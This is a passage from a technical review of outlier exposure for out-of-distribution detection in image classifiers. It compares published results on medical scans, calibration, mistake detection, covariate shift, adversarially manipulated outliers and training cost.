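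An extra class also suits this task because all the known images show apple leaves, so one boundary around them excludes nearly everything else. Liznerski and colleagues found that a few hundred outliers were enough when the known images were this uniform. Shah's tests don't include leaves from another crop or apple leaves with an unfamiliar disease. These would be much harder to detect, and a grower is more likely to photograph them.

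The size of the gain on flowers is uncertain because Shah's table gives the ordinary classifier an AUROC of 41.5%, while the text gives 58% for what appears to be the same test. The text also reports an AUROC of 81% for the ordinary classifier when images are scored by the distance from their features to those of the nearest training images. This is almost as good as outlier exposure and doesn't use the pool.

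### Medical scans and factory defects

A pool of photographs is least useful when the outliers are subtle variations on a specialised image. For example, a hospital's detector may have to tell abnormal scans from normal ones. Almost any network can learn to separate scans from photographs of dogs and furniture without learning what a normal scan looks like. Almost no images in the pool resemble an abnormal scan, so training does little to lower the classifier's confidence on such scans.

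*RODEO* compares ImageNet photographs with outliers made by altering the known images. The table gives AUROC on unmanipulated images, although the detectors were also trained to handle manipulated ones.

| Known images | Random noise | ImageNet photographs | Altered known images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.4 | 87.3 | 87.4 |
| Head CT scans | 59.0 | 61.8 | 87.3 |
| Brain MRI scans | 45.3 | 69.3 | 76.3 |
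| Covid-19 scans | 40.7 | 62.7 | 79.6 |
| Manufactured goods | 41.9 | 64.6 | 61.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the two kinds of realistic outlier worked equally well. On head CT scans, the photographs were barely better than random noise, while the altered scans raised the AUROC by more than 25 points. This is probably because an altered scan still looks like a scan, so the network has to learn finer differences.

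However, altering known images did not work well on manufactured goods, where the outliers are defects such as scratches. It did slightly worse than using ImageNet photographs, which did not do well either. Artificial outliers have to resemble the actual defects, and a scratch or a missing part may be as hard to imitate as to find in a collection of photographs.

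## What does outlier exposure cost the classifier?

Outlier exposure barely changes the classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images of the known classes. It reduces performance more when images of those classes look unfamiliar, for example because they are blurred, and when an operator uses the classifier's confidence to find its mistakes.

### Accuracy on ordinary images

In the original CIFAR-10 experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues measured an error rate of 5.16% after ordinary training and 5.27% after fine-tuning with outlier exposure, a difference of about 11 images in 10,000. Training from scratch with the pool lowered the error to 4.26%. They don't explain this improvement, but the pool came from the same collection as CIFAR-10, so it may have helped the network learn features that suit CIFAR images.

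In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues used ImageNet photographs as the pool, and accuracy fell slightly.

| Known classes | Accuracy: ordinary training | Accuracy: outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.06% | 94.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.25% | 76.84% |
| ImageNet-200 | 86.37% | 85.82% |

The two drops in CIFAR accuracy are about as large as the variation between runs, but the ImageNet-200 drop is clearer. Some training methods that use no outliers reduce accuracy more. G-ODIN, for example, lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy to 74.46%. RegMixup, which nearly matched outlier exposure on near outliers for ImageNet-200, raised accuracy there to 87.25%. Post-hoc detectors don't affect accuracy, because they leave the classifier unchanged.

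A larger weight $\lambda$ on the pool could reduce accuracy further. A survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), warns that a network shared by classification and outlier detection may face an inherent trade-off between the two. In the formula for the ideal classifier, $\lambda$ does not affect accuracy, because the uniform guess adds the same amount to every class and so leaves the most likely class unchanged. But a real network has limited capacity and training time, and with a large $\lambda$ the pool can take up too much of both.

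Raising $\lambda$ lowers confidence even in the ideal case. With ten classes, the ideal confidence for an unambiguous known image in a region where the pool is as dense as the labelled data is 0.92 for $\lambda = 0.1$, 0.70 for 0.5 and 0.40 for 2. Known-class images in the pool also lower confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues chose $\lambda$ so that the effect on accuracy would be negligible, which partly explains the tiny drop in accuracy in their fine-tuning result.

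### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it labels 100 images with 80% confidence, it should label about 80 of them correctly.

To measure this, Hendrycks and colleagues sorted predictions by confidence into groups of about 100 and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The root mean square (RMS) calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap between the two. If half the groups have 90% confidence but 80% accuracy, and the other half have no gap, the error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.10^2}$, or 7.1%.

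They first applied temperature tuning, which divides a classifier's logits by a single number chosen to best fit some held-out labelled images, to both classifiers. Then they tested on equal numbers of known images and outliers, and counted every prediction on an outlier as wrong.

| Known classes | RMS calibration error: temperature tuning | With outlier exposure as well |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 22.3% | 4.8% |
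| CIFAR-10 | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.7% | 8.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.0% | 6.9% |

The paper's appendix on training from scratch gives different calibration errors for CIFAR-10, 9.50% after fine-tuning and 6.15% after training from scratch. These are identical to the FPR95 figures for the same two networks, so they are almost certainly a copying error.

The equal mix strongly favours a classifier trained to give outliers low confidence. Suppose an ordinary classifier has 95% accuracy and 95% confidence on known images, and 70% confidence on outliers. Suppose also that outlier exposure leaves its accuracy on known images unchanged but lowers its confidence to 90% on known images and 15% on outliers.

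| Share of outliers in the test | RMS error: ordinary classifier | RMS error: after outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.0% | 5.2% |
| Half | 49.5% | 11.2% |

The ordinary classifier is perfectly calibrated on known images but looks far worse on the equal mix of known images and outliers. How often outliers appear in use determines which classifier's probabilities are more trustworthy. Hendrycks and colleagues report no calibration results for known images alone, so their improvement doesn't show that confidence became more accurate on the classifier's actual task.

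Even a uniform prediction for an outlier counts as overconfident in this test, because every label is wrong and confidence can't fall below 10% with ten classes. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried rescaling each confidence $p$ to $(p - 1/K)/(1 - 1/K)$, where $K$ is the number of classes, which turns 10% into zero when there are ten classes. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the error after outlier exposure from 9.3% to 6.7%.

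### Catching the classifier's own mistakes

Low confidence can also indicate that the classifier has probably mislabelled an image from a known class. A doctor might review every scan that a diagnostic model labels with low confidence, whether the scan shows an unknown disease or a known one that is hard for the model to recognise.

In *OpenMix*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested this use of confidence with 300K Random Images as the pool. They set the threshold to keep 95% of the correct predictions and counted the wrong predictions that also passed.

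| Network | CIFAR-10: ordinary | CIFAR-10: outlier exposure | CIFAR-100: ordinary | CIFAR-100: outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 43.3% | 46.9% | 65.7% | 71.1% |
| Wide ResNet | 30.2% | 38.8% | 56.6% | 63.0% |
| DenseNet | 38.6% | 45.9% | 62.8% | 70.4% |

Outlier exposure let more mistakes through in all six comparisons. If the Wide ResNet made 500 mistakes on CIFAR-10 images, about 151 would pass after ordinary training and 194 after outlier exposure. The harm was smaller when measured over all thresholds. The Wide ResNet's AUROC for telling right predictions from wrong ones stayed at 93.1% after rounding on CIFAR-10, but fell by about two points on CIFAR-100.

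Zhu, Cheng and colleagues found that outlier exposure made the classifier less confident in its correct predictions, which brought their confidence closer to that of its wrong predictions. They also found that the features of each class formed a tighter cluster relative to the distance between classes. Tight clusters help separate outliers from the known classes, but they discard information about which known images are hard to classify.

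The ideal formula suggests another cause. It can assign the same confidence to an ambiguous pet and to a truck that is easy to classify but resembles images in the pool, even though the classifier is far more likely to be wrong about the pet.

Their own method replaces the uniform target with an extra class for outliers and trains on blends of labelled and pool images. The extra class alone gave little improvement over ordinary training. They attribute this to the pool's unrelated images differing too much from the known images that the classifier gets wrong.

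### Known classes that look different

The strongest objection to outlier exposure is that a classifier that learns to be unsure about a wide range of images may also become unsure under covariate shift, for example when a cat is in fog or photographed with a different camera.

Li, Lu and colleagues make this objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, published in July 2025. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, with and without outlier exposure, and averaged three runs of each. The pool was TIN-597, OpenOOD's set of 597 ImageNet classes, and $\lambda$ was 0.5. They then measured accuracy on three sets of known-class images:

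- STL-9, which is the STL-10 dataset without its monkeys, a class that CIFAR-10 lacks.
- CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.
- CIFAR-10-C, which consists of CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and compression.

They report that outlier exposure lowered accuracy by over 10% across these datasets. If a classifier had correctly labeled 80 of 100 foggy or unfamiliar-looking images, a drop of ten percentage points would reduce that to 70. OpenOOD measured a drop of only about half a point on ordinary images.

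Lower confidence doesn't by itself change the predicted label, but it allows smaller errors to change it. Suppose the correct probabilities for a blurred image are 90% cat and 10% dog, and the network treats the image as 95% pool-like. The ideal formula then gives 14% for cat and 10% for dog, a margin of four points compared with 80 for an ordinary classifier.

The choice of pool may explain part of the loss. The pool, TIN-597, comes from ImageNet, as do STL-10's labelled images and the shrunken photographs that CINIC-10 adds to the CIFAR images. A network that learned to treat ImageNet's style as a sign of an outlier would be unsure about ImageNet cats and ships, even though the pool contains neither. This can't directly explain a loss on CIFAR-10-C, whose images all come from CIFAR-10. A test with 300K Random Images as the pool would help show how much of the loss comes from the choice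 of pool, since those images share their source with CIFAR-10.

The two sets of results also conflict, and the conflict is unexplained. Li and colleagues state that accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell significantly, but OpenOOD found a loss of only 0.43 points. Both used the same type of network and the same pool, and Li and colleagues adapted OpenOOD's code.

#### Other evidence for the trade-off

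Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, had already found the same pattern. They compared ordinary training with seven methods, including training toward uniform predictions, energy training, POEM and WOODS. Six of the seven produced classifiers that were less accurate than the ordinary one on images under covariate shift. For some methods, even slight noise lowered accuracy by about 15%.

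They also prove a lower limit on the error under covariate shift. In simplified notation,

$$\text{error}_{\text{shifted}} \;\ge\; C - \sqrt{2\,\big(H_{\text{out}} - \ln K\big)} - 2d$$

Here $H_{\text{out}}$ is the average uniform penalty on the test outliers, $d$ measures how differently the available networks can behave on outliers and on shifted images of known classes, and $C$ is a constant for the task. As predictions on outliers approach uniform, $H_{\text{out}}$ approaches $\ln K$, the square root shrinks and the lower limit rises. If $d$ is large, the limit may be too low to matter. Zhang, Feng and colleagues argue that $d$ is limited in practice because some outliers closely resemble known images.

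But "error" in this theorem means cross-entropy, which rises when confidence falls, even if every prediction is correct. A correct prediction made with 95% probability adds 0.05 to the total, and one made with 30% adds 1.20. So the theorem supports the claim that outlier exposure lowers confidence on shifted images, but the evidence that it lowers accuracy comes from the experiments.

Energy training has the same problem, because its gradient on each logit of a pool image is proportional to that class's probability. If the classifier gives an image of a brick wall 91% for "truck" and 1% for each other class, energy training pushes the truck logit down 91 times as hard as any other, which also flattens the prediction.

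#### Is the trade-off avoidable?

The seventh method in the comparison is Zhang, Feng and colleagues' own, called decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL). Confidence combines uncertainty about whether an image comes from a different distribution than the training data with uncertainty about which class it shows. DUL separates the two and uses only the first to detect outliers, so detection no longer has to make the class prediction less certain. They report that DUL detected outliers better than earlier methods without losing accuracy under covariate shift. If the result holds up, the loss of accuracy under covariate shift comes from the uniform target, and a classifier could learn from a pool of outliers without it.

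Researchers also disagree about whether low confidence on shifted images is always a fault. Zhang and colleagues want a detector to accept a blurry dog, as a person would. When they added damaged and restyled photographs to the known images, the AUROC of most detectors on near outliers for ImageNet-1K fell by more than 10%. Those detectors used classifiers trained without a pool, so outlier exposure is not the only cause of the problem.

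*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues instead that a detector should reject images changed so much that the classifier's answer can't be trusted. Both positions make sense for different images. Rejecting foggy photographs discards mostly correct answers if the classifier is still right about 90% of them, but prevents mistakes if it is right about only 30%. Neither case justifies training that lowers its accuracy from 90% to 30%.

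#### The wider critique

Li and colleagues also argue more broadly that a classifier trained only to tell cars from trucks need not learn what distinguishes a dog from both, so its features and confidence don't measure whether an image is an outlier. In their view, outlier exposure doesn't solve this, because the network can still only output the known classes.

Li and colleagues tested an alternative, an extra class for outliers. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outliers. It then detected bottles and cans as outliers, which resemble the ones in training, but missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This is a weakness of a pool with two kinds of object, but it is much weaker evidence against a pool with hundreds. Their CIFAR-10 classifier became better at detecting most sets of unknown classes after training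 with TIN-597.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) calls their argument complementary to its own finding that some apparent failures come from faulty tests. One benchmark included a training class among its outliers, and fixing this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The critique of covariate shift doesn't depend on such tests, because it is based on accuracy on known classes.

### Outliers that someone has manipulated

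An attacker can also easily undo the classifier's low confidence on outliers. In 2020, Chen and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outlier exposure, and small pixel changes raised the share of outliers it accepted from 3.66% to 99.94%. The AUROC fell from 98.8% to 0.3%, which means the classifier ranked almost every manipulated outlier as more familiar than the real known images.

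An ordinary classifier accepted all the manipulated outliers, so outlier exposure didn't create this weakness. The attack requires access to the network's weights. In a weaker attack, Chen and colleagues made 75 versions of each outlier, damaged by blur, noise and similar effects, and kept the one the detector scored as most familiar. Outlier exposure accepted 56% of these, compared with 100% for the ordinary classifier. Their method, ATOM, lowered that to 25%.

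### Computation and memory

With 128 labelled images and 256 pool images per step, each step processes three times as many images as ordinary training. Fine-tuning limits the total increase because it uses the pool for fewer epochs. On CIFAR-10, 100 epochs of ordinary training process about 5 million images, and ten epochs of fine-tuning add 1.5 million, or 30%. Training from scratch with the pool for 100 epochs instead processes about 15 million.

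The larger batches also need more memory, because the network stores intermediate results for 384 images instead of 128. The weights take up the same space, so total memory use rises less than threefold. A team with a small GPU can process the batch in parts, which saves memory but not computation.

Outlier exposure adds computation only during training. The detector computes its score from the same class probabilities as the prediction, so it needs no second network and no stored training features. In OpenOOD's timing tests on ImageNet photographs, plain confidence added almost no time to a prediction, while RotPred, ASH and KNN could take orders of magnitude longer. For a classifier that handles millions of images a day, the computation saved could soon exceed the computation used for fine-tuning.
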